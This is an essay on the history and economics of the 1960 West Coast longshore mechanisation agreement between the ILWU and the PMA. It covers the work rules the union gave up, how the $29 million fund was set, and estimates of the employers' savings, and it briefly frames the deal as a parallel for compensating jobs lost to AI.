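# The 1960 West Coast Longshore Mechanisation Agreement and Compensation for Jobs Lost to AI

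## West Coast dock work before 1960 and how the agreement came about

The 1960 agreement, formally the Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization and often called the M&M agreement, was a contract between dockworkers on the US Pacific coast and their employers. Negotiators signed it on 18 October 1960 for the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) and the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which bargains on behalf of West Coast shipping and cargo-handling employers. In return for money from the employers, the union gave up work rules, the contract terms and customs that fix how a job is done and how many people must do it.

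Workers in other trades still study the deal. In *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves*, IBEW 1245, a California union of utility workers, presented it to its members as evidence that organised labour can protect a livelihood while technology changes the work. Artificial intelligence raises the same problem of whether people who lose work to a technology can win payment for the loss, and what would make anyone pay, but for a much larger group. The dockworkers had institutions that made employers willing to pay, and these took about 25 years to build.

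### Cargo by the piece, labour by the day

Before containers, most packaged goods travelled loose, as sacks, crates, barrels and bales. A gang, the crew assigned to one hatch of a ship, moved them. Keller's *Decasualization of Longshore Work in San Francisco* (1939), a federal study based on the port's hiring records, describes a standard San Francisco gang of 16 men: six on the dock, six in the hold, two winch drivers who took turns signalling at the hatch, a tractor driver and a boss. The dock men stacked a load on a board. The winch driver hoisted it in a sling and lowered it through the hatch, and the men below took it apart and packed each piece into place. Carelessly packed boxes could fall on someone, as FoundSF's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed* points out, and a newcomer needed several years to learn to pack well.

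According to IBEW 1245, unloading 10,000 tons of sacked sugar took five gangs seven ten-hour shifts, or 6,650 man-hours. By the 1950s sugar was shipped loose in bulk, and unloading the same tonnage took 1,000 man-hours.

Dock work was also casual, meaning that employers hired men for one job at a time and owed them nothing afterwards. Keller wrote of the dock worker that "for him insecurity is frequently the only certainty". Ships arrived irregularly and their owners wanted them turned round fast, so demand for labour varied widely from day to day, and every employer had reason to keep a surplus of men nearby for busy days. In San Francisco men gathered on the docks each morning while foremen picked crews from the crowd, a practice called the shape-up. A man turned away at one pier could not know whether the next was short of men.

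Seattle, Portland and Los Angeles had replaced the open crowd with halls run by employers, which the men called "fink halls". Keller credits the halls with some rotation of work, though with very uneven results. But Lindsey, in *1948 West Coast Maritime Strike*, describes blacklists of union supporters, bribes for jobs, and favoured men working steadily while others waited for weeks.

### The 1934 strike, the hiring hall and the register

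Where West Coast dockworkers had a genuine union, it was the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which is still the separate union for dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts. Strikes in San Francisco had failed in 1916 and 1919. Harry Bridges, a San Francisco longshoreman who became head of the ILA's Pacific district in the mid-1930s, later testified that the companies had won by playing one port against another. His testimony appears in the National Labor Relations Board's *Shipowners' Association of the Pacific Coast* (1938), a ruling that also gives a history of bargaining on the coast.

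In 1934 West Coast longshoremen demanded a single contract for every port and union control of hiring. On 9 May they struck along the whole coast, and seamen and other trades soon joined them. The longshoremen turned down two proposed settlements, one of which the national president of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), had signed. Two strikers died of gunshot wounds in San Francisco on 5 July. At the end of the month the men went back to work, after both sides agreed to let a board appointed by President Roosevelt arbitrate.

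The arbitrators issued their award on 12 October 1934. They set a basic wage of 95 cents an hour and a six-hour day, with overtime after that. They also defined longshore work as all handling of cargo between the ship and its first place of rest on the dock. That definition mattered later because it set the union's jurisdiction, meaning the work its members had a recognised right to do. Both sides had cared most about hiring, and the arbitrators ordered each port to send out all its dockworkers through a hiring hall. Employers and the union would run the hall jointly and split its costs, and the union would choose the dispatcher, the official who assigns men to jobs.

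San Francisco's hall opened on 4 March 1935. It worked roughly like this:

- A joint committee, with equal numbers from each side, kept a register of the port's regular dockworkers and decided when to add names.
- Employers ordered gangs from the hall. Some gangs worked mainly for one company and the rest went wherever the dispatcher sent them, and the hall evened out their hours over time.
- Men outside the permanent gangs each placed a numbered metal plug in a board when they were ready to work, and the dispatcher called them in that order.
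- When registered men ran short, the hall drew on outsiders, mostly members of related maritime unions.

Keller's figures for the four weeks ending 12 September 1937, a busy period, show how much this changed. The 4,339 registered men who worked earned an average of about $169 each. A further 1,054 men, a fifth of everyone on the docks, were unregistered. They earned about $26 each, and together received less than 4 per cent of the total pay. The register gave its members a steady living partly by shifting irregular work onto unregistered men. Keller thought this did the unregistered men little harm, since most had another occupation.

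From 1935 San Francisco also issued permits to a middle group of men, who got work only after the union's members had been offered it. In 1937 they made up about a sixth of the register. By the time of the 1960 agreement, the ranks were known as A men, B men and casuals. A men were fully registered, B men were partly registered and had second call on work, and casuals were unregistered and worked only when there were too few A and B men.

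With a register of this kind, employers and the union negotiate the size of the workforce. Before the hall opened, the San Francisco employers wanted a small register and the union wanted a larger one. Within about a year they had swapped positions, because every added name now meant less work for the men already on the list. Joint control over entry also let the two sides shrink the workforce through retirement, death and resignation, without laying anyone off.

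An often overlooked clause of the 1934 award left employers free to introduce labour-saving devices, provided that these did not endanger the men's safety or health. Employers therefore had a formal right to use machines 26 years before they paid for one, but the power the men had acquired on the job stood in their way. According to IBEW 1245, dockworkers stopped work hundreds of times through the late 1930s to limit the weight of loads and fix the size of gangs. The results became a complicated set of local rules.

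### A single contract for the coast

After another coastwide strike, from October 1936 to February 1937, the Pacific district left the ILA. Its longshoremen voted 7,073 to 2,263 to join the Committee for Industrial Organization (CIO), a newer and more militant federation of unions, and the district became the ILWU. Only four locals, all on Puget Sound, stayed in the ILA.

On 21 June 1938 the National Labor Relations Board certified the ILWU to represent Pacific coast dockworkers as a single bargaining unit. It rejected the argument of the ILA and its parent federation that a unit could not legally be larger than one employer. The board treated the coast as one unit because the employers had coordinated wages for years and had formed a coastwide association. The holdout ports were exceptions at first, but their dockworkers later joined the ILWU, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics'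 *Wage Chronology* (1977), the US government's record of the industry's contracts.

The coastwide unit gave the union much of its leverage, which is what one side can make the other lose by refusing to agree. A shipping line facing a strike in one port can send its ships to another, but every major port from Seattle to San Diego was under the same contract, so the nearest alternatives were far away.

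Employers made a serious attempt to break this arrangement in 1948. A year earlier, Congress had passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which banned the closed shop (a workplace that hires only union members) and required union officers to swear they did not support the Communist Party. The employers' association hoped to dismantle the hiring hall and get rid of Bridges and other left-wing leaders. Clark Kerr, who tried to mediate, recalled the employers' president announcing that whatever the union demanded, the answer was no. Bridges replied that the union had not yet decided on its demands but would never take no for an answer.

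The strike began on 2 September and lasted 95 days. Employers put their losses at $4 million a day, the Wanganui Chronicle reported in *Settlement Of The U.S. Longshoremen's 74-Day Strike* (1948), and they eventually gave way. Lindsey attributes this to the union's internal democracy, which kept a divided membership together. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, puts more weight on a change of mind on both sides, with the employers accepting Bridges as a legitimate president and the union taking more responsibility for preventing unauthorised stoppages. The two explanations are reasonably compatible, since employers had little reason to accept Bridges until they had failed to remove him.

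The settlement became known as the "new look". Both sides gave up strikes and lockouts during the life of a contract and agreed to send unresolved disputes to binding arbitration. The hiring hall stayed in place pending a court ruling. In June 1949 the employers' association merged with the shipowners' body that dealt with seamen to form the PMA. The ILWU did not strike the whole coast again until 1971.

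### From "guerrilla resistance" to a trial year

Contract bargaining was more peaceful than daily work. Through the 1950s employers complained about oversized gangs and other local practices, while the union contested new methods port by port. The idea of a trade came up in 1956, when the union asked for a shorter shift at the same daily pay and the PMA agreed to consider it if the union dropped certain work practices. An arbitrator rejected the request for a shorter shift in 1957.

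That year in Portland, Bridges asked the union's caucus, where delegates from the locals set bargaining policy, whether to keep "our present policy of guerrilla resistance" or adopt a more flexible policy in exchange for specific benefits. Longshoremen called the second option getting a "share of the machine".

The union's leaders had several reasons to consider a sale. Keesling writes that high handling costs were driving coastal cargo onto trucks and trains, and that the leaders feared the government would impose worse terms if they refused to change. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a history critical of the deal, adds that the union was isolated after the CIO expelled it in 1950 over alleged communist domination, and that its members were pressing for pensions and health benefits. A 1957 union study concluded that the union could probably negotiate a contract that allowed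 full use of machinery while protecting the men. Its aims included a shorter working day at the same take-home pay, and guaranteed weekly pay if machines reduced the work.

Bridges also tried to arrange joint national bargaining with the ILA, which would have kept employers from turning to ports on the other coasts. The talks failed, and he went ahead without the ILA.

The two sides first agreed to a trial. In a three-year contract signed on 10 August 1959, employers agreed to pay $1.5 million into a fund over the first year, and the union agreed to admit labour-saving devices. The fully registered workforce would stay at its 1958 level, less normal attrition, and gang sizes would not change until the two sides reached a final agreement on the fund. Neither side yet knew how to share out the money or what employers would pay after the first year, so they gave themselves up to a year to study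 both questions.

In April 1960 the caucus voted to use the fund to hold the earnings of fully registered men at the equivalent of 35 hours a week, and to ask for another $3 million. Talks opened on 17 May. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the employers now offered a guaranteed wage in return for freedom to change machines and work methods. The union accepted the approach, but the two sides could not agree on exactly what the employers were buying or how much they should pay. They settled wages separately in June, with a rise of 8 cents an hour, and argued about the rest until October.

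The agreement gave employers relief from rules on the weight of loads, repeated handling of cargo and the size of gangs. In return, they promised to put a total of $29 million into a fund, including the 1959 money, and not to lay off fully registered men because of higher productivity. The fund would pay for early retirement, death and disability benefits, and an income guarantee that topped up pay when available work fell below a set number of hours a week. It would also pay a vested benefit, a lump sum at retirement that was earned by years of service and separate from the pension. B men and casuals had no claim on the fund.

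Union members debated the plan in meetings along the coast before the signing. According to Carlsson, more than a third of the votes were against it, and younger men were especially critical. The agreement took effect in January 1961.

### Timeline, 1934 to 1972

Most of these dates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the National Labor Relations Board and Keesling.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
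| 9 May 1934 | Longshoremen strike in every West Coast port |
| 12 October 1934 | Arbitrators order jointly run hiring halls |
| October 1936 to February 1937 | Second coastwide strike |
| Summer 1937 | The Pacific district leaves the ILA and becomes the ILWU |
| 21 June 1938 | Federal board certifies a single coastwide bargaining unit |
| September to December 1948 | A 95-day strike ends in the "new look" settlement |
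| 3 June 1949 | Employers form the PMA |
| 1957 | Bridges asks the caucus to choose between resistance and a sale |
| 10 August 1959 | Trial contract with a $1.5 million fund |
| 18 October 1960 | Both sides sign the 1960 agreement |
| January 1961 | The agreement takes effect, to run until 1 July 1966 |
| July 1966 | A five-year renewal raises retirement payments and drops the income guarantee |
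| 1 July 1971 | The ILWU strikes, with container work among the main issues |
| 9 October 1971 | A court injunction under the Taft-Hartley Act halts the strike |
| January 1972 | The strike resumes |
| 21 February 1972 | Members ratify a contract that guarantees A men 36 hours' pay a week, ending the strike after 134 days |

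## The work rules the union gave up

The 1960 agreement, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), has 60 numbered paragraphs, more than half of which concern how cargo moves. Some of the rules these paragraphs relaxed were written in the contract or in arbitrators' awards. Others were unwritten restrictions that longshoremen enforced on the job, which the union also agreed to drop.

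Local managers were unsure what the agreement allowed, so they sent the PMA long lists of questions. Its answers run to 37 pages. They give the employers' reading of the clauses, which the union did not always share, but they describe the old practices in more detail than the memorandum does.

### The weight of a load

The men in the hold had to empty each sling board by hand, so lighter loads made it harder for a boss to speed up the work. Keesling gives the load limit as 2,100 pounds, though the contract also set maximum loads for particular commodities.

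In 1939 the employers argued before an arbitrator that, outside this schedule, only health and safety limited the loads they could order. They had a respectable case, since the contract still contained the 1934 clause on labour-saving devices. Morse (1939), in *Arbitration Award 04/03/1939*, ruled against them. He cited a new section of the 1938 contract that gave the schedule's purpose as "a reasonable loading and discharging rate". The limits therefore governed the pace of work as well as safety. Morse held that joint committees in each port would have to apply the same criteria to goods not on the schedule.

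The memorandum kept the limit on load size only for loads that longshoremen had built, and only if the method, conditions and number of men were the same as when the two sides negotiated the limit in 1937. In all other cases the employer could order any load that was safe and practical and did not speed up the individual worker. Adding men or a machine counted as a change, so an employer could avoid the limit by putting a lift truck in the hold.

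Loads that arrived at the dock ready-made were also exempt from the sling load limit. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Q&A Sling Load Limits* (2025), a modern posting of the original answers, one manager describes a smelter in Tacoma that stacked copper bars in loads of ten, each load weighing 2,850 pounds. The limit for copper was nine bars, so the dockworkers had been taking one bar off every load before hoisting it. Nine bars weigh about 2,565 pounds, which suggests that 2,100 pounds was not the limit for every commodity. Under the new terms, all ten bars went into the ship. The men could still object if the work in the hold became onerous.

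The union kept the load limit on paper, but with very wide exceptions. Weir (2012), in *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen*, an essay hostile to the deal, complains that the union did not keep even this limit, which is close to the truth given those exceptions.

### Cargo that had to touch the dock

When goods arrived piece by piece, the first place of rest on the dock was a simple boundary for longshore work. Pallets made that boundary expensive to keep. If a truck driver arrived with cargo already stacked on a board, the rules required someone to unstack the cargo and set the pieces on the floor, or "skin", of the dock. Longshoremen then stacked the same pieces on another board for hoisting. Employers called this repeated work "multiple handling".

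Paragraph 10 of the memorandum reads, in full, "There will be no multiple handling." The paragraphs after it redefine the place of rest. A pallet coming off a truck now reached its first place of rest wherever the employer chose to have it unloaded, and it could go from there to the ship's hook intact. A pallet coming off a ship reached its last place of rest when longshoremen stored it on the dock just as it had left the hatch, and the consignee's driver could then take it away.

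Employers could make this saving without any new machines because lift trucks and pallets were already on the docks. The requirement to unpack had kept employers from using this equipment fully.

### The men at a hatch

Keesling writes that eight holdmen customarily worked each hatch. The memorandum set a basic gang of nine: only four holdmen, a gang boss, a winch driver, a hatch tender to signal to the driver, and two sling men to attach the loads. This gang was enough when machines did the moving and stowing in the hold. If men had to handle the cargo themselves, the employer had to add two "swing men" for unloading and four for loading.

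The table counts the men at one hatch, including swing men as holdmen and leaving out men on the dock. For the old custom, it assumes Keesling's eight holdmen and the same five men outside the hold.

| Position | Old custom | New minimum, machine handling | New minimum, hand unloading | New minimum, hand loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gang boss | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Winch driver | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
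| Hatch tender | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sling men | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Holdmen | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| **Total** | **13** | **9** | **11** | **13** |

Employers saved four men in 13 on machine handling, two on hand unloading and none on hand loading. Ports varied. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Q&A Gang Sizes and Manning* (2025), Seattle already used a ship's gang of ten and did not have to enlarge it.

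Employers could also get up to twice as much labour from a hand-loading gang of the same size by ending "four-on four-off", a practice in which half of the eight holdmen worked while the other half rested. Over an eight-hour shift, the employer paid for 64 man-hours in the hold and got 32 hours of work. The memorandum explicitly did not sanction this practice or any variation on it, although it kept the contract's relief breaks and allowed for some men being idle at points in the work cycle. The PMA told managers that they "must insist" on all the men working.

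Managers could also replace men with machines in a hand-handling gang. For each machine and driver they brought into the hold, they could send one man elsewhere, as long as four basic holdmen stayed.

The new minimums for machine and hand handling applied immediately, but gangs on other existing operations stayed at their old size until the employer asked for a review. A review could not cut a general cargo gang below nine men, though there was no minimum for bulk cargoes such as grain and ore. When an employer introduced a new method and the union would not agree on the number of men, the employer could impose a number, which the union could contest afterwards.

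### What the union kept

The union kept its jurisdiction over dock work. Only longshoremen could build loads on the dock, sort cargo there, move it around the terminal, take it off longshore boards, or stack it in high piles and break the piles down, though employers did not have to order any of this work. The union stopped insisting on unnecessary work, but the trade was less one-sided than a list of lost rules suggests, because the employers confirmed its claim to the work that was needed.

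In some places the longshoremen's claim to dock work grew stronger. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Q&A Place of Rest and Multiple Handling* (2023), truck drivers from the Teamsters union had been sorting cargo on the dock for customers' convenience, under an understanding from 1950. Under the new agreement, they could load pallets on their own trucks, at the tailgate or on a loading platform, but could no longer sort cargo or build loads on the dock. The coast contract for 1996 to 1999, which the Pacific Maritime Association (2025) has posted, still reserved much the same list of tasks for longshoremen.

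A manager asked the PMA whether Teamsters could unpack a container that had reached its final place of rest on the dock, and the PMA said yes. That answer looks more important now than it probably did then, because the question of who should handle the contents of containers became one of the main issues in the 1971 strike.

The men also kept some protection against overwork. The memorandum banned "speed up", which it defined as an onerous workload on the individual, not higher output from better organisation, machines or the removal of restrictions. When a manager asked how he could avoid speeding up the sling men if improved methods raised production, the Pacific Maritime Association's *Q&A Provisions for Efficient Operations* (2025) replied that the two were unrelated. The distinction is clear enough in principle but was harder to apply in a hold, because a faster hook could mean more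 lifting for each man unless the employer added men or machines.

Some local protections also survived. Los Angeles had a rule against moving dock men to work aboard ship. According to IBEW 1245, the rule partly served to protect older and injured men who could manage only the lighter work. The Pacific Maritime Association told its members that the agreement had not cancelled this rule. According to the association's *Q&A General* (2025), managers also could not order a skilled driver to do manual labour.

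Finally, the union kept its right to file grievances, but on worse terms. Under the 1938 contract, work continued during a dispute "under the conditions that prevailed prior to the time the dispute arose". Under the 1960 agreement, it continued as the employer directed, unless there was a genuine danger to health or safety. An employer who wanted a larger load or a smaller gang therefore no longer had to win his case first. He could often make the change immediately and gain from any delay while the union tried to reverse it.

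### What the dropped rules were worth

The Pacific Maritime Association (2019), in a letter about a terminal at the Port of Los Angeles, called containerization "a revolutionary advance included in" the 1960 agreement. Critics have given a similar account. FoundSF's *B Men and Automation*, written in the mid-1960s, describes a contract that allowed the unrestricted introduction of containers and automated machinery. On this view, the union foresaw containerization and agreed to it in exchange for money.

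Paul Hartman challenged that account in *Collective Bargaining and Productivity* (1969). He argued that the employers had mainly bought the freedom to handle ordinary cargo with fewer restrictions, and denied that the 1960 deal was an automation agreement.

The PMA's figures, which Keesling reprints, show that tonnage handled per hour rose by about 31 per cent between 1960 and 1965. The figures include all general cargo but only a fifth of dry bulk tonnage, because bulk needs much less labour per ton.

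| | 1960 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted cargo, million tons | 19.9 | 26.7 |
| Longshore hours, million | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| Tons per hour, 1960 = 100 | 100 | 130.8 |

Longshoremen handled about a third more cargo in almost the same number of hours. The index hardly moved in 1961, at 100.6, then rose to 111.6 in 1962. The slow start may reflect the time employers needed to renegotiate local rules through the coast committees.

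As Keesling warns, a figure for tons per hour cannot separate the effect of dropping a rule from that of a new machine or an easier cargo. He notes that the PMA kept much more elaborate records from 1960 to 1963, then abandoned them as statistically unacceptable. Hartman's explanation of the increase is therefore less certain than the increase itself, but other evidence supports his explanation. Containers carried only 494,000 tons through the West Coast ports in 1960, and employers had held a contractual right to use labour-saving devices since 1934. The rules that the memorandum changed most concerned sacks, boxes and pallets.

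The deal was partly about machines. Its first paragraph lists the right to use labour-saving devices among its aims, and the union's leaders expected mechanisation to eliminate jobs. But in the first five years the employers gained mostly from conventional work.

### The union demands machines

Many longshoremen experienced the gain as heavier work. *B Men and Automation* reports, citing a bulletin of the union's San Francisco local, that the accident rate rose 20 per cent in the first year of the contract. This figure covers only one year and comes from one side of the argument, so it does not prove that the new rules caused the rise, but it fits the union's complaint that employers were raising workloads without mechanising.

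By 1963 Bridges was demanding that employers bring in machines. Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023) quotes him telling the PMA's negotiators, "The days of sweating on those jobs should be gone". The shipping lines were reluctant to spend the money. Larger loads and harder-working gangs were already raising output, and forklifts cost more than a change in the rules.

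The union then filed grievances over the lack of machinery on the docks and in the holds. The memorandum gave it some support, since it obliged employers to provide more men or machines if moving an oversized load by hand would overburden a worker. In June 1965 the employers lost the arbitration and had to supply more forklifts and winches. Marc Levinson's *The Box*, a history of the container and the source for this episode, calls the proceedings among the strangest in any industry.

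The union went to arbitration to obtain machines. IBEW 1245 quotes Bridges as saying that the union cared less about getting more men than about "getting machines to make the work easier". The union had given up rules that spread heavy work among many men, and without machines the remaining men had to carry more of it. The case also supports Hartman's view that machines did not produce most of the gain, because if they had, the union would have had little reason to go to arbitration to obtain them.

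### Whether the rules were property

Keesling writes that the union decided informally in 1957 to let employers "buy out the property rights" of registered longshoremen. The phrase implies that the men owned something and that employers should have to pay to get it.

There is a reasonable argument for this. The load limits were terms of a contract that the employers had signed, and in 1939 Morse had enforced them against the employers' wishes. The men had accepted other terms in return and arranged their working lives around the bargain. If an employer could cancel such a rule without paying for it, he would keep all of the saving and the men would bear all of the loss. The longshoremen's phrase, a "share of the machine", rests on the slightly different claim that workers deserve part of the gain from a new method whether or not they had a right to the old one.

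Employers saw many of the rules as abuses. Paul St. Sure, the PMA's president, wanted to be rid of practices that the association considered outmoded and wasteful. Some had never been in any contract, and the men had imposed them by stopping work. The union itself was uneasy about defending idleness. IBEW 1245 recounts that lift trucks left some men with so little to do that people on the docks called them "witnesses", yet in arbitration the longshore union denied any wish to preserve such jobs. That denial made it difficult for the union to claim ownership of the practice. In the 1938 contract, the union had also promised not to use subterfuge to curtail production, so an employer could say that he was paying for something he had already been promised.

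Weir objects from the opposite direction. He saw the rules as part of an experiment in workers' control that had lasted since the 1930s, and as protection for everyone who worked in a hold, including men not yet hired. The registered men of 1960 could vote to exchange the rules for retirement money, but younger and later workers would have to do without them. On this view, if the rules were property, they belonged to those workers too.

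The memorandum describes the fund as a return for a revised contract and never mentions property, so it does not settle the question. Its terms, though, look more like a lease than a sale, because the employers were paying for the union's continued cooperation, which it could still withdraw. The employers could withhold up to $13,650 for each day that the union defied a ruling or stopped work in breach of the agreement. The arrangement also expired in July 1966, and the employers had to pay again to renew it.

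## How the price was set and what employers gained

A union that gives up work rules for money can set the price in two ways. It can take a share of what the employers save. To do that, the two sides compare the hours needed to move a ton of cargo before and after the change, put a money value on the difference and divide it. This requires measurements that both sides trust, and it pays the union little if the savings are small. Alternatively, the union can take a fixed sum and let the employers keep all of the savings. It is then paid even if the savings never come, but it gets nothing extra if they are larger than expected.

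In 1960 the longshoremen and their employers settled on a fixed sum. For about two years, both sides had expected to base the price on a share of the savings, as the longshoremen's phrase "share of the machine" suggests.

### Why the employers stopped measuring

The union proposed to base the employers' contributions on a productivity measure, the man-hours saved. When talks opened in May 1960, Paul St. Sure announced that the PMA wanted a complete contract and would not accept another interim one like that of 1959. *30 Years of Collective Bargaining*, a thesis on St. Sure's career (Winter, 1991), reports that a week later he presented a proposal that dropped the productivity measure. The union's negotiators, who had assumed the employers would ask for more time to study the figures, objected to losing the measure but kept bargaining.

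The employers had a practical objection to measuring the hours saved. Lincoln Fairley, the union's research director, later explained that a count would lump together the effects of new equipment, abandoned rules, better supervision and better docks. The employers asked why longshoremen should profit from expensive ships and loading gear that the shipping lines had bought.

Max Kossoris, who ran the western office of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, thought the main reason was control. In his account, the men running some of the larger steamship companies decided in early 1960 that sharing gains with the union invaded management's prerogatives. They preferred to "buy out" the rules and the union's opposition to machines. The PMA never gave its reasons publicly, but Winter calls this explanation plausible. It fits the employers' wider aims, since a union with a percentage of the savings would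 have had an ongoing interest in how each company ran its docks, and probably a claim to see the companies' records.

Once the measure was gone, the two sides had to bargain over the price. A union delegate from Los Angeles said, "We'll give up our rules, for a price," and added that the men valued them highly. The negotiators took five months to decide "how much and what for". They agreed on $5 million a year. The union's caucus had voted in April to ask for only $3 million, but by October the employers were also getting much more than another trial year.

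A faction of employers in the PMA thought any price was too high. They regarded the fund as a bribe for something management already had the right to do, and they doubted that the union would keep its word. Days before the signing, a member of the PMA's executive committee refused to ratify the deal. St. Sure, who had insisted on a unanimous vote, reportedly picked up his papers and walked out. The committee called him back and approved the deal unanimously.

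### What the employers agreed to pay

The $29 million fund consisted of $1.5 million from the trial contract and $5 million a year for five and a half years. According to Keesling, $3 million of each year's $5 million was for early retirement, vested benefits and death benefits, and $2 million was for the income guarantee.

West Coast longshoremen worked 22.3 million hours in 1961. $5 million came to about 22 cents for each of those hours and 5 per cent of the employers' $98.6 million longshore labour cost. The wage rise of June 1960, by comparison, was 8 cents an hour.

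Trustees from both sides ran the fund. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's memorandum, if a year's maximum payment could not cover the promised benefits, all the benefits would shrink in proportion. The employers therefore knew the most they could owe. The longshoremen bore the risk of a sudden collapse in work, because many claims at once would have reduced what each man received.

Either side could ask for a review of the fund's purposes, but no more than twice and not in the first 18 months. The yearly reviews of the main contract excluded mechanisation. Even if the savings were very large, the union could not reopen the price before July 1966.

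The employers also wanted protection in case the union took the money and kept stopping work. The penalty of up to $13,650 a day for defiance or stoppages applied even if only one local was responsible, and it permanently reduced the total that the PMA owed. The two sides would negotiate the exact amount according to how much of the coast had stopped, and the coast arbitrator would decide if they could not agree.

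The maximum was roughly one day's share of the fund's $5 million annual income. This was trivial compensation for employers, who had put their losses in the 1948 strike at $4 million a day, but it came out of the longshoremen's own benefits. A 30-day stoppage of the whole coast would have cost the fund about $410,000, or 8 per cent of a year's income. The left-wing novelist Harvey Swados argued in 1961 that the clause would discourage militancy, which was presumably one of its purposes.

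As a further condition, the PMA wanted an assurance that employers could deduct their contributions from taxable income as they paid them. The union promised to help obtain it, and the two sides would have to renegotiate if the government refused.

### How the employers divided the bill

The PMA kept the right to decide how to raise the money from its members. Its choice led to a lawsuit, and the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Volkswagenwerk Aktiengesellschaft v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1968) gives an unusually full account of who paid.

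A committee of the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA) considered several formulas. A minority wanted to use the membership dues formula, which combined tonnage and hours worked in a ratio of 40 to 60. The majority preferred tonnage alone, and the members agreed. According to the PMA, the levies began on 16 January 1961. The rates were 27½ cents per "revenue ton" for general cargo and 5½ cents for bulk cargo. A revenue ton was either 2,000 pounds or 40 cubic feet, depending on how the trade customarily recorded the cargo. In December 1961, after a year in which tonnage had fallen, the rates rose to 28½ and 9 cents. The PMA later charged employers of marine clerks by the hour, which brought in about 12 per cent of the fund.

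A levy on hours would have fallen hardest on companies that still used a lot of labour, and it would have raised less money as hours fell. With a levy on tonnage, a company paid the same amount per ton whether it moved the cargo by machine or by hand. The company also kept all the savings from cutting hours.

The arrangement worked badly for Volkswagen, which brought more than 40,000 vehicles a year to the coast, mostly on ships it had chartered. The PMA decided to count cars by volume. An average Volkswagen came to 8.7 tons by volume but 0.9 by weight, so the levy was $2.35 a car instead of 25 cents. That would have added 22.5 per cent to the company's unloading costs, against an average of 2.2 per cent for other general cargo. Unloading cars was already highly mechanised, so Volkswagen also had less to gain from the agreement than most.

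Volkswagen refused to pay the charge. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the employers should have filed their formula with the Federal Maritime Commission, the agency that regulated shipping agreements. It sent the case back and told the commission that a fair charge had to be reasonably related to the benefit received. The ruling did not change the employers' agreement with the union.

In most other cases the levy stayed within the industry. Most stevedoring companies, which employed the longshoremen, passed it on to their clients, the shipping lines. The lines were usually PMA members too and did not pass it on to their own customers, so the employers as a group bore most of the cost, at least directly.

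### The labour savings, 1961 to 1965

Keesling estimates the employers' savings by calculating how many hours each year's cargo would have taken at the 1960 rate of 0.837 tons an hour, then valuing the hours saved at that year's labour cost. In 1965, for example, longshoremen moved 26.7 million tons in 24.4 million hours. At the 1960 rate, the same cargo would have taken 31.9 million hours, so the employers saved about 7.5 million hours, worth roughly $40 million at $5.31 an hour.

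Keesling gives only one total, nearly $4.1 billion for the whole period up to 1977. Applying his method to the first five years gives much smaller amounts.

| Year | Hours worked, million | Tons per hour | Labour cost per hour | Hours saved, million | Value of hours saved, $ million | Due to the fund, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 22.3 | 0.842 | $4.42 | 0.14 | 0.6 | 5 |
| 1962 | 21.2 | 0.932 | $4.65 | 2.40 | 11.2 | 5 |
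| 1963 | 22.5 | 0.964 | $4.89 | 3.42 | 16.7 | 5 |
| 1964 | 22.5 | 1.041 | $5.08 | 5.48 | 27.9 | 5 |
| 1965 | 24.4 | 1.095 | $5.31 | 7.52 | 39.9 | 5 |
| **Total** | | | | **18.96** | **96.3** | **25** |

The employers lost money in 1961, when they owed the fund $5 million and saved less than $1 million. By the end of 1962 they were slightly ahead. Over the first five years they saved nearly four times what they owed, and over 40 per cent of the savings came in the fifth year. Over the full life of the agreement, which included half of 1966, they saved about $128 million and owed $27.5 million.

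### How far to trust the figures

These sums compare what happened with what would have happened if productivity had stayed at its 1960 level while wages rose as they did. The employers' actual costs did not fall by anywhere near $96 million. Labour cost per hour rose 29 per cent between 1960 and 1965, which offset most of the gain in output per hour, so the labour cost of handling a ton fell only from $4.94 to $4.85. If the saved hours are valued at the 1960 labour cost of $4.13 an hour, the five-year total drops to about $78 million.

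Part of the total also reflects growth in trade, because the faster rate saved money on every extra ton. With 1960's tonnage, the 1965 saving would have been closer to $30 million than $40 million.

The mix of cargo is harder to correct for, because the table counts a ton of loose sacks the same as a ton on a pallet. The table does not necessarily overstate the gain, though. Hartman, whose estimates Keesling quotes, put the rise in productivity at about 20 per cent by 1963 and 32 per cent by 1964, while the table implies 15 and 24 per cent. Using Hartman's figures for those two years would add about $14 million to the savings.

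Not every hour saved can be attributed to the agreement, because employers had been introducing machines before 1960 and would presumably have continued. The sums also exclude what employers spent on equipment.

However, the table omits the savings from shorter port stays. A ship in port earns nothing while its owner still pays for the vessel and crew, so faster loading saves money even when it takes the same number of man-hours. Air Freight News quotes Fairley's description of port stays falling from a week to as little as a day, which saved capital costs as well as labour. Most of that fall probably came later, with container ships, but even a small reduction in the early 1960s would have been valuable.

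Carlsson's history gives a much larger estimate, putting the industry's savings between 1960 and 1966 at about $200 million, compared with $29 million for the workers. Carlsson gives no source for the $200 million and does not explain what it includes. Keesling's method gives $128 million in labour savings for the same contract, and Kossoris, in an estimate published in 1966, put the employers' net gain at $120 million. Carlsson's total could reach $200 million if it included ship time, but that is a guess. Carlsson also counts wage increases as part of the workers' $29 million, but that was only the size of the fund, and the employers paid wage increases separately.

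The savings were therefore probably several times the payments, but the multiple depends on what one counts. Carlsson's figures imply a ratio of seven to one, which is much less reliable than the four to one in the table.

### Whether the union sold too cheaply

Critics of the agreement can make a strong case from these numbers. The $25 million due to the fund by the end of 1965 was 26 per cent of the labour savings. Half of the savings would have been $48 million. The union had asked for a share of the savings, and the employers had refused just before the savings became large.

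The employers may also have known more than the union did. Winter writes that they came to the 1960 talks with a nearly complete accounting of the past year's productivity gains. If so, they had seen evidence of what looser rules were worth before they insisted on setting the price without regard to it.

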